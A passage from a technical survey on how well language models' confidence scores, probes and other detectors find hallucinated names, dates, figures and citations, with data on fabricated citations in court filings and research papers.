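The *Atlas* gives the broadest picture of larger models. It covers 33 models, tested in March and April 2026 on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. The AUC of stated confidence ranged from 0.50 for the tiny Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. Averaged over the models, confidence was most useful in applied and professional subjects (AUC 0.75), which include some of the fields where people are likely to ask for advice. It was least useful in formal reasoning and natural science (about 0.66), where questions tend to involve calculation.

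AUC rose between several generations of models, for two different reasons. Cacioli examined questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected 35% of Opus 4.1's confident errors, and average confidence in the rest fell from 89% to 81%. Google's Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of Gemma 3 27B's confident errors, but its confidence in the rest hardly changed, and its stated confidence in new errors averaged 91%.

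Both kinds of progress raise the AUC but affect a flagging layer differently. Opus 4.5's remaining errors became easier to find. Gemma 4 made fewer errors, but they were about as hard to find as before. Improvement in the Opus line levelled off after version 4.5, with AUCs of 0.71 for version 4.1, 0.80 for 4.5, 0.81 for 4.6 and 0.79 for 4.7.

The portrait study is good evidence of more recent progress, though only on one narrow task. Of the 14 models tested in June 2026, the worst stated a confidence 29 points above its accuracy, and most stated confidence no more than 2 points higher when right than when wrong. The five models released in July stated confidence between 6 points below and 3 points above their accuracy. GPT-5.6-sol, Fable 5 and the cheaper GPT-5.6-luna stated confidence 8 to 12 points higher when right than when wrong. GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5 are also the two models Sánchez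 tested on documents, and one of them was still badly overconfident there.

### Why stated confidence runs high

One explanation is that a model contains better information about its errors than its stated confidence reflects. In *Distilling Self-Consistency*, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.55 on trivia questions. A score based on the probabilities for the answer's first word reached 0.70, and a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state reached 0.84. However, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which stated confidence did better than word probabilities in models trained for chat.

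Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced where inflated confidence arises in two open models with 3 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question and then rate its confidence in the answer. When the model was confident in a wrong answer, they replaced it with the right one and had the model rate that instead. In many cases, its confidence fell sharply. By comparing the model's internal activity in the two versions, they identified which parts of the network were responsible for the inflated confidence.

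A few components, mostly in the middle and later layers, were behind the model's preference for high numbers over low ones when rating its confidence. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components were enough to reproduce most of this preference, and removing them eliminated about three-quarters of it. Adjusting ten components while the model rated its answers reduced Llama 3.2 3B's calibration error on questions about little-known facts from 0.57 to 0.02. However, calibration error can fall just because every score drops to the average accuracy, which wouldn't help find errors. This may have happened here to some extent, since a gentler adjustment left a higher calibration error of 0.06 but made individual scores better match whether each answer was correct.

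Training can also keep confidence high. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three open models and found that fewer than 5% had a confidence below 50%, whether the answers were right or wrong. Reinforcement learning, which reinforces the better answers a model generates, can penalise misplaced confidence. But the model learns only from answers it generates, so if it almost never states 20% confidence, that response is almost never reinforced, even where it would have earned a better reward.

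### Correcting and training confidence

The simplest remedy is to rescale the model's scores without changing the model. Temperature scaling, for example, converts a confidence p to its log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), divides by a constant T, and converts the result back. T is the value that best matches the new scores to the model's accuracy on a labelled sample. Temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores, so it can improve calibration but leaves the AUC unchanged.

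The correction also holds only for similar questions. On the clean documents, a T of about 2.65 would lower GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence from 98.5% to 83%, which matches its accuracy. On the charts, the same T would lower its confidence from 98% to 81%, making it underconfident, since it got 97% right.

Training can change the ranking as well. A common reward for reinforcement learning is

reward = z − (c − z)²

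where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. A wrong answer earns −0.90 if the model states 95%, but only −0.04 if it states 20%.

Wang and colleagues added a preparatory stage called CalibSFT to get the model to try low confidence numbers. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the share of attempts that were right and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts are right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. The stage then trains the model on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. It teaches low confidence on wrong answers without teaching the faulty reasoning behind them.

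The next table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. All the training questions were mathematical, and each column averages eight benchmarks. Calibration error is in percentage points.

| Training | Maths: calibration error | AUC | Other subjects: calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 0.72 | 47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 32 | 0.73 | 52 | 0.64 |
| Reward for answers and confidence | 14 | 0.82 | 31 | 0.69 |
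| The same, after CalibSFT | 9 | 0.86 | 18 | 0.71 |

The gains are large in mathematics. In other subjects, the full method cut the calibration error by more than half but raised the AUC by only 0.05. Training on one subject evidently does more to lower a model's overall confidence than to teach it which of its answers in other subjects are wrong. Rewarding correctness alone made calibration outside mathematics slightly worse.

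Cacioli's experiment with Gemma 3 4B shows why the training data must include errors. The planned version trained only on questions the model usually got right, so nearly all the target scores were high, and the AUC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. A second attempt, outside the registered plan, included questions it usually got wrong and raised the AUC to 0.77. The model then gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Flagging the 5% group would mark half of the answers and catch about 77% of the errors. But the model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 57% to 50%, so the training had introduced some of the flagged errors.

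### Confidence for each claim in a long answer

Nearly all these tests ask for one short answer with one confidence score, but a long answer needs a score for each claim. While writing the audit paper with help from Fable 5, Sánchez received accurate tables of results and three invented statements about the paper's design, all in the same tone. In this one case, a single score for the whole reply would not have separated the accurate tables from the invented statements, and a flag based on the type of claim would have sent the reader to the figures, which were correct.

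Abbasli and colleagues calculate a score for each claim from two signals:

confidence = α × agreement + (1 − α) × verification

Agreement is the share of repeated answers that contain the claim. Verification is either the average probability of the claim's words or the model's stated confidence in the claim, which the model chooses from 14 phrases that are converted to numbers. The weight α is set separately for each model on labelled data, which can also be used to rescale the scores.

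On trivia questions, the method gave GPT-4o a calibration error of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for temperature scaling of the whole answer's word probabilities. But the method was worse at finding errors, with an AUC of 0.62 against 0.77. The best α for GPT-4o on these questions was 1, so the score used only agreement, not the model's stated confidence.

The method failed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. GPT-4o's calibration error rose to 0.41, and its AUC was 0.37, worse than guessing, because it tended to give higher confidence to false claims than to true ones. Having one model cross-examine another about its answer, looking for contradictions, gave a calibration error of 0.11. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that confidence alone isn't enough for such questions and that a system also needs an active check. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones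 may avoid these particular misconceptions, but the same problem can arise wherever a model has learned something false.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes calibration-aware generation, which uses confidence while the model is still composing its answer. The model reasons as usual but labels each step reliable or unreliable, then writes an answer that relies on the reliable steps. To produce training examples, the researchers used VeriScore, the claim-checking program described earlier, to search for evidence on the claims in each step. They counted a step as reliable if enough of its claims had support. GPT-5 then removed or toned down whatever in the original answer came from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this editing raised the share of supported claims from 68% to 80%, and 96% of the edited answers contained nothing new.

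Luo and colleagues trained open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters this way. They scored them with a measure that combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, so a model can't do well by saying very little. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-14B improved from 67 to 73 and Llama 3.1 8B from 62 to 72. Training models to decline questions they would probably get wrong lowered Qwen3-14B's score to 44, because a refusal also withholds claims that would have been right.

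The improvement is probably real but may be smaller than it looks, because VeriScore both supplied the training labels and graded the results. Its labels also record whether a search found support for a claim, so the model may learn to leave out true claims that are poorly documented online. The finished answer doesn't show readers the labels, the claims the model dropped, or which of the remaining claims are still wrong.

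## Whether errors concentrate in names, figures and citations, and which detectors find them

Flagging names, figures, dates and citations has a lift above 1 only if claims containing them are wrong more often than other claims. If 60% of the claims in an answer contain a name, and so do 60% of the false claims, flagging names has a lift of 1, even though most of the false claims contain one. In the most detailed labels available, names, dates and numbers are wrong about one and a half times as often as the average word.

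### Error rates by kind of word

Those labels come from HalluEntity, a set of 157 ChatGPT biographies that Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* They started from FActScore, a 2023 dataset that splits the biographies into short statements labelled true or false. GPT-4o marked the words that made each false statement wrong, and the team corrected its output. If a sentence gives the right birth date but the wrong birthplace, only the birthplace counts as false. The resulting dataset has 18,785 pieces of text, mostly one or two words long, and 15% of them are false.

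Yeh and colleagues also ran spaCy, a program that tags parts of speech and names, over the biographies. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures and assume about 22% of all words were wrong. The 22% is higher than 15% because the false pieces tended to be longer.

| Kind of word | Share of words | Wrong | Share of all wrong words | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, dates and numbers together | 26% | about 34% | about 40% | 1.5 |
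| Numbers | 4% | 36% | 7% | 1.6 |
| Proper nouns | 18% | 31% | 25% | 1.4 |
| Ordinary nouns | 18% | 34% | 26% | 1.5 |
| Adjectives | 7% | 29% | 9% | 1.3 |
| Prepositions | 15% | 12% | 8% | 0.5 |

The first row is close to what a type flag would mark. Its error rate is an estimate, because Yeh and colleagues say only that it is nearly double the 18% for all other words. Names are often wrong, but about 60% of the wrong words are elsewhere. Numbers have the highest error rate in the table but account for only 7% of the errors.

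Even a lift of 1.5 is probably too high, because the comparison includes words such as "he" and "on", which nobody would flag and which the labels treat as correct unless they belong to a longer false phrase. Ordinary nouns, which in a biography include occupations and subjects of study, were wrong slightly more often than proper nouns, so names were not clearly more error-prone than other words that carry the content of a claim. However, names of people lower the average for names. They were wrong only 13% of the time, probably because the prompt had already given ChatGPT the name of the person to write about. Other kinds of name often had error rates above 30%.

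A word's position in the sentence predicted errors about as well as its type. The last six words of a sentence were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 9% for the first six. Flagging the end of every sentence, regardless of content, would have been as precise as flagging numbers. Sentences often start with something the reader already knows and end with new information, which may also explain part of the error rate for names and dates.

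### Newer datasets

Dates and places can have very different error rates. In *FactNet* (2026), GPT-4o answered single questions without any documents to consult, and got 34% of dates and periods wrong but only 13% of locations. If a flag treated the two alike, places would be checked as often as dates, even though a check on a date would be 2.7 times as likely to find an error. These figures can't be used to calculate the lift for ordinary answers, because the researchers chose the mix of questions.

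Errors in real conversations also concentrate in certain topics. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), 251 of 800 answers (31%) from 25 models contained a hallucination. The rate was 60% for questions about mathematics and numbers, and the same for questions about dates and calendars. Answers flagged for those topics would therefore be nearly twice as likely as average to contain a hallucination, but the flag would mark whole answers rather than specific claims. The errors may not be in the figures themselves, since a model can reason badly from correct dates. In 85 of the 251 faulty answers, the model contradicted the user's own message, which a search for names or figures would not reveal.

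In the most recent study, *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that numbers and dates have the highest error rates of any type, but they measured this on FActScore, the same 2023 source that HalluEntity uses. They also counted every name in a false statement as an error, even if the name was right. Neither ChatGPT's old biographies nor GPT-4o's answers can show whether current models make errors in the same types of content.

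SciHal, a 2025 competition for finding false claims in AI answers to research questions, can't show whether errors concentrate in names and figures. The organisers, Li, Palfi and colleagues (2025), introduce it in *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*. Its labels include "numeric error" and "entity error", but the organisers had a language model alter 75% of the claims to balance the types of error, as Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025) explain in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*. The share of numeric errors is therefore a design choice, and can't be used to calculate a meaningful lift.

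SciHal's labels also include "opposite meaning", "misrepresentation" and "missing information". A claim that reverses a study's finding can contain the same names and figures as a correct one, so the type of claim doesn't help tell them apart.

None of these datasets gives a separate error rate for citations. Biographies contain few citations, and spaCy's tags have no category for them. The evidence for flagging citations therefore has to come from elsewhere, mainly courts and journals.

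### Word probabilities on the same biographies

The HalluEntity biographies also make it possible to compare names with confidence estimates. Yeh and colleagues tested five scores based on word probabilities. Under the simplest, a word is doubtful if its probability is low. A second uses entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words.

Both scores partly reflect how predictable the wording is, as noted earlier. Claim-conditioned probability, which Fadeeva and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to correct for this. At each word, it takes the model's most likely alternatives, and a small classifier sorts them by whether they keep the meaning, contradict it or change the subject. The score is then

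claim-conditioned probability = probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning ÷ probability of those that keep or contradict it

Suppose a model has written "The deposit law took effect in" and gives "1996" a probability of 30%, "1997" 10% and "July" 40%. The probability of "1996" is low largely because the model might have named the month first. If the classifier counts "July" as neither agreeing nor conflicting with "1996", the corrected score is 30 ÷ (30 + 10), or 75%, and the remaining 25% reflects doubt about the year.

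The next table shows how the five scores did with Llama 3 8B, each at the threshold that gave it its best F1 on the same data. The shares flagged and the lifts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Score | AUC | Pieces flagged | Precision | Recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 0.57 | 62% | 0.18 | 0.74 | 1.2 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 76% | 0.17 | 0.86 | 1.1 |
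| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 100% | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 29% | 0.26 | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 26% | 0.38 | 0.66 | 2.5 |

Claim-conditioned probability did so badly that its best threshold flagged everything. SAR gives more weight to words whose removal changes the meaning of the sentence. It can miss names, because deleting "Santa" from "Santa Cruz" barely changes the meaning of the whole sentence.

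Focus did best, and it is partly a type flag. It scores only the keywords that spaCy picks out, which are largely names. It also carries over doubt from earlier words, so a wrong club early in a sentence makes the later details look doubtful too. Focus marked about as much of the text as flagging every name, date and number would, but its lift was 2.5, compared with 1.5 for flagging them all. The comparison is rough because one figure counts pieces and the other counts words, but it suggests that a confidence estimate can improve on a type flag even when the estimate is weak on its own. Focus still marked many correct names, including "American" and "A Bronx Tale".

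These results reveal little about how well a model's word probabilities identify its own errors. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, and Llama 3 8B then assigned probabilities to the words, so the scores measure how unlikely the text was according to a different model. Yeh and colleagues tried 17 models for this scoring, and larger ones were rarely much better.

### Detectors that judge each fact

Newer detectors have improved on Focus in average precision. *Enoki* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts from the answer, verifies each one and maps the verdicts back to the words. On HalluEntity, its average precision was 0.55, compared with 0.40 for Focus, 0.37 for GPT-5.2 prompted to mark errors directly, and about 0.15 for random scores. A version of Enoki that extracts facts with fixed rules instead of a language model reached 0.47. Enoki and GPT-5.2 were much closer in AUC, at 0.80 and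 0.78.

Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models as detectors on HaluCheck, a benchmark in English and Chinese. They had language models plant errors in Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions by crediting one person's achievements to another, changing a number or inventing a detail. Each tested model had to say whether a text contained a hallucination, and could answer "uncertain" for half a point. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84%, but most of the others scored between 50% and 70%, and guessing would score 50%. Almost all the models were much worse at locating the error, which a flagging layer has to do, than at noticing that there was one.

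A product that uses such a detector should treat an answer of "uncertain" as a flag. Qiu and colleagues also wrote encyclopedia entries about things that don't exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 often answered "uncertain" on the English entries, while some smaller models were more willing to call them hallucinations. A layer that flags only what the detector calls a hallucination would therefore catch fewer inventions with the stronger models.

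Schopf and colleagues submitted the best of nine entries for SciHal's simpler task, deciding whether a reference supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Their combination of three small classifiers reached an F1 of 0.60, while prompting alone reached 0.49 with DeepSeek-R1 and 0.43 with GPT-4o. When they told DeepSeek-R1 to split each claim into parts first, its score fell to 0.44, because it rejected claims with one unsupported detail that the experts had accepted as a whole. The scores are low partly because the test contained only claims on which a human expert and a language model had originally disagreed.

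### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when someone asks it the same question several times. Ordinary entropy treats "1903" and "in the year 1903" as different answers, whereas semantic entropy puts them in one group. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model usually judges. If p is the share of answers in each group, then

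semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose a model dates a prize to 1903 seven times out of ten, to 1901 twice and to 1911 once. The semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be zero if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

The method suits short questions with one right answer. In a long answer, someone first has to decide what the question is. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, cut the answer off just before each name or date, had the model continue from there ten times, and grouped the continuations. One likely weakness is that the text can often continue in several true ways. After "She later worked in", a model might write Paris, a laboratory or the 1920s, and all three could be right. Conversely, once an answer has started telling a false story, every continuation may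 agree with it.

### A detector trained on names, dates and citations

Obeso and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a detector of their own, which reads the internal state of the model while it writes. To train it, they needed long answers in which every invented name was labelled. They got these in four steps:

1. They collected more than 20,000 prompts about specialist topics, famous people, landmark court cases and research that calls for references. Each prompt asked for as many specific details as possible.
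2. Five open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, wrote answers to samples of these prompts.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations in each answer, searched the web for each one, and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The last two both counted as hallucinated.
4. A program matched each labelled phrase to the original text and discarded any that did not appear there word for word, in case Claude had invented something itself.

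The detector is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal state h at each word and turns it into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The simple version, a linear probe, leaves the language model unchanged. The stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's layers.

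Training needs a measure of how wrong the probe is, called a loss. The obvious choice penalises every word in a false phrase that gets a low score. But in "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and there is no reason for the probe to react to "born". Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two terms:

loss = (1 − ω) × (sum of the penalties for each word) + ω × (sum of the penalties for the highest-scoring word in each labelled phrase)

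The penalty for a score p is −ln p if the label is "hallucinated" and −ln(1 − p) if it is not. Suppose the phrase is false and the probe scores its four parts 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the word-by-word penalties add up to 6.3, mostly because of the low scores for "born in". The penalty for the highest score alone is only 0.1, because the probe scored the part that matters high. If the phrase were true, the penalty for that 0.9 would be 2.3, so the probe also learns to give every part of a correct phrase a low score.

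During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every word, which is easier, and later concentrates on the most telling word in each phrase. In the word-by-word term, words inside labelled phrases count ten times as much as the others, because the many ordinary words would otherwise outweigh them.

The next table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The long answers were to general factual prompts, and the medical answers came from a set not used to train the probes. Recall is the share of hallucinated phrases the detector catches when it wrongly flags 10% of supported phrases.

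| Method | Long answers: AUC | Recall | Medical answers: AUC | Recall | Short trivia answers: AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 24% | 0.84 | 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% | 0.98 | 95% |

Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 names, dates and citations, 200 of them false. Flagging by type would mark all 1,000. The best probe would mark 224 and catch 144 of the 200 errors, so 64% of its flags would be right. Semantic entropy would mark 158 and catch 78.

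Entropy looks much better on short trivia answers than on long ones. On Llama 3.1 8B's trivia answers, ordinary entropy had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe. Many earlier studies tested confidence estimates on this kind of question, so their results may not carry over to the long answers people get from chatbots. The trivia test was also easier because Obeso and colleagues removed borderline cases, keeping only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

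One drawback of the LoRA probe, not shown in the table, is that its adapters change what the model writes. With the light restraint that most of the experiments used, Llama 3.1 8B's answers won only 34% of comparisons with the original model's, where 50% would be a tie. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities raised this to 53% and lowered the AUC only from 0.894 to 0.890, so a product should use that version.

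A product can also run the probe in a different model from the one that wrote the answer. When Obeso and colleagues did this with their five models, the AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Outsiders can't read the internal states of commercial models, but they could run the probe in an open model as it reads the finished answer. Probes in larger models did better whichever model had written the text.

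### Asking the model about its own sentences

In an appendix to the same study, Obeso and colleagues tested a simpler approach. After a model had written an answer, they showed it one of its own sentences and asked it, yes or no, whether the sentence contained a hallucination. The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on short trivia answers and fell to between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers.

Llama 3.3 70B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B at judging its own sentences, and training the models for this task helped only slightly. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. Asking about whole sentences worked better than asking about single names. To keep the labels clean, the team left out sentences that mixed correct and invented details, although those are where readers most need to know which part to doubt.

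### Errors in the labels

A detector trained on automatic labels also learns the labels' mistakes. To measure these mistakes, Obeso and colleagues rewrote Wikipedia passages as chat replies, planted 904 errors and ran their labelling process on the result. It caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly marked 15.8% of the correct phrases as errors. In a separate check of 50 phrases from real answers, a person agreed with 84% of the labels.

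If 20% of the labelled phrases were false and the same false-alarm rate applied, nearly two-fifths of the "hallucinated" labels would be on true statements. Many of these would probably be details the search couldn't confirm, since "insufficient information" counts as hallucinated. The probe may therefore learn to flag obscure facts as well as false claims. Flags on obscure facts could still be of some use to a reader, but they wouldn't identify errors.

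Claude correctly labelled every phrase it picked out that contained a planted error, so it must have missed the other 175 planted errors by never picking them out. Any errors it missed this way in the real answers would be left out of the test and could not lower the probe's score.

### What the probe's score leaves open

The AUC of 0.90 measures how well the probe ranks false names against true ones, after Claude had already found the names. A flag based on claim type would mark every name the same way, so its AUC on this test would be 0.5, however useful it might be on the whole answer. The test can't show whether errors are more common in names than in other claims.

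It does support a two-step design, in which one program finds the names, dates and citations and an error detector then chooses which of them to flag. Every type needs the second step, since the probe did about equally well on dates, people, organisations and the other tags with enough examples to measure.

The probe isn't yet reliable enough to block answers automatically. Obeso and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B stop and decline to answer whenever the probe's score rose above 0.5. On hard factual questions, this cut wrong answers from 55% of all questions to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 21% to 10%. Flagging would have left those right answers in place for the reader to check.

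### SpanUQ and a closer comparison

SpanUQ, a program by Zhang and colleagues that scores each phrase from a model's internal state, offers a better basis for comparing signals because people judged the results. Five annotators checked 2,000 claims by the small open model Qwen3-14B, citing an outside source for each verdict, and found 18.6% false. The table shows how many of those errors each signal would catch if it flagged the most doubtful 20% or 40% of claims, calculated from the published error rates among the unflagged claims.

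| Signal | Errors caught at 20% flagged | Lift | Errors caught at 40% flagged | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 55% | 2.7 | 75% | 1.9 |
| Entropy | 35% | 1.7 | 58% | 1.4 |
| Agreement between ten answers | 31% | 1.5 | 53% | 1.3 |
| Self-reported confidence | 29% | 1.5 | 52% | 1.3 |

Self-reported confidence did only a little better than chance, but the test put it at a disadvantage because the model gave one number for its whole response and every claim in it got that number. Agreement between answers had the same disadvantage.

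A proper comparison would give every claim in the same answers both a type flag and a separate stated confidence, then count the errors each one caught. Neither Yeh and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues did this. Zhang and colleagues had most of what this required, since they also ran spaCy's name tagger over the answers. But they only tested whether the tagger could find the claims, and did not report how often the tagged claims were wrong.

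The tagger found just 40% of the claims. Some of those misses come from the scoring method, because a short name inside a long claim might not overlap with it enough to count as a match. Still, flagging only names evidently leaves much of an answer unmarked.

In the ChatGPT biographies, marking the 26% of words that were names, dates or numbers would have caught about 40% of the wrong words. In Qwen's answers, flagging 26% of claims by stated confidence would have caught roughly 36% of the false ones. This difference is too small to favor either method, given that the two studies used different models, texts and units, and both methods perform far worse than SpanUQ.

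SpanUQ's training labels treat an error as certain if the model repeats it every time. Zhang and colleagues report that only 8.6% of the claims with low uncertainty labels were false, but 1,709 of the 2,000 claims had such labels, so they contained about 147 errors, or 39% of the total. Even a probe that reproduced its labels perfectly would miss these errors if it flagged only claims above the halfway mark on the uncertainty scale.

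A type flag might catch some of these, but Zhang and colleagues did not report how many of the 147 were in names, dates or figures.

### Real names with a false link

In a relational error, every name is real but the connection between them is false. For example, one answer that Obeso and colleagues collected stated that the US Senate never ratified something because Senator Henry Jackson opposed it. The Senate and the senator are both real, but the story connecting them may be invented. A real figure credited to the wrong source is the same kind of error.

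Such errors are common. Among the wrong answers in *FactNet*, 34% confused one person or thing with another that had a similar name or a close connection, and 28% gave a different date from the correct person's life, such as a date of death instead of a date of birth. HalluEntity also includes such errors, labelling a birthplace as hallucinated if the person was born elsewhere, even if the town exists.

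A type flag can mark these claims but may lead the reader to check the wrong thing. According to the tenant's answer, Petra Vanniken wrote the first survey of deposit disputes. If someone else had written it, a reader who looked up her name would still find a real housing economist and might stop there. Looking up the name is enough to catch a court case that doesn't exist, but to catch a relational error the reader has to check the whole statement. The flag should therefore cover the statement and not just the name.

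These errors are hard for detectors to locate because no single word is wrong. Claude was supposed to mark only names, dates and similar items, but it sometimes marked a longer phrase when it couldn't trace an error to one of them. Half of the labelled phrases were no longer than five words or pieces of words, but a tenth were longer than about thirteen. Marking longer phrases caught errors that a strict list of names would have missed, but made it less clear what the probe detects.

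SpanUQ made mistakes in both directions. In an answer about the University of Alabama, it gave an uncertainty score of just 0.09 to the claim that Kennedy sent federal troops, although most of the model's other answers that mentioned the point contradicted it. In a biography, it correctly treated an actor's appearance in *The Manchurian Candidate* as certain, but gave a score of 0.85 to the role he played, which none of the other answers contradicted. The probe by Obeso and colleagues may do better, since it reached an AUC of 0.88 on mathematics problems, where the errors are not invented names. They did not score relational errors separately, so it is unknown how many the probe catches.

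## Fabricated citations and misattributed figures in courts, research papers and products

Invented citations are the best-documented AI errors outside the laboratory, because judges and editors have recorded thousands of them. These records show which errors get past authors and reviewers and how well a simple lookup works, but they can't replace the error rates missing from the detector experiments.

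### Court filings

The largest collection is a database of court decisions that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in April 2025. It listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). About two-thirds come from the United States, where court records are easier to search. In October the company Vaquill counted 1,492 American cases out of 2,184. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by late October.

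Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, with ten fabricated authorities, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers went back to ChatGPT for copies of the opinions and submitted the text it made up. A search of a legal database would have exposed the fakes.

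Most of the people caught were representing themselves, but some were experienced lawyers. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report about a senior English prosecutor who cited an imaginary case in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response during an internet search.

The number of cases per quarter has fallen in 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. But the latest figures are probably incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but lists only 117 for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably older decisions.

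Several courts now require lawyers to check citations, so the law in effect flags this type of claim for verification. From the start of 2027, the 10th Circuit, a US federal appeals court, will require filers to certify that a person has verified every cited authority and quotation, and it can strike a document or dismiss an appeal if they don't (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). Connecticut's rule also covers evidence that AI produced, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Pennsylvania is considering its own rule, according to the Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026).

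Florida's rule requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited", as quoted in the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Confirming that a case exists is easier than confirming that it is cited accurately. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer's filing attributed fake quotations to real cases. After the other side complained, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. According to Brinsa, the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

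### Research papers and reports

Fabricated references have also passed peer review. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, examined the 4,841 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 and found fabricated citations in 53 of them, about 1%. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) identifies nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences over two years, half of them from the most recent, EMNLP 2025. Consultancies have had similar problems. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*, describes hallucinations in a KPMG report on AI.

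Two much larger audits estimated how common the problem is. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched databases for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. Some real references never match because they contain typing errors or cite obscure sources, so the team counted only the excess over the unmatched share from before ChatGPT. By August 2025, this excess ranged from 0.21% of references on the biology server bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. By this estimate, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

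*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises the other audit, which appeared in *The Lancet*. The audit found 4,046 fabricated citations in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, or about one in 24,000 of the references it verified. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 is one in 370. The two figures cover different periods and come from different methods. The *Lancet* audit verified only references with a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or a PubMed number, so it would miss an invented reference that had neither. Zhao and colleagues' method includes such references, but it can't identify which unmatched references are fake.

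Both audits found a steep rise. The share of biomedical papers with a fabricated citation rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Existing safeguards stop few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of invented references pass moderation at the preprint server arXiv. They also traced bioRxiv preprints to their journal versions and found that 85% of the invented references remained.

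### Noticed errors and actual error rates

Collections of cases can't show that citations are the most common kind of AI error, because they contain only errors that somebody noticed. An opposing lawyer has a good reason to look up a cited case and can do it in minutes, but may not challenge a false causal claim in the same brief. MPR News (2025) reported that in July 2025 Charlotin already suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than the database covered.

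Court cases also can't be used to calculate how often AI-written citations are fake, because nobody knows how many filings contain correct ones. And court records don't include how confident the model was, so they can't be used to test whether a confidence flag would have caught the fakes.

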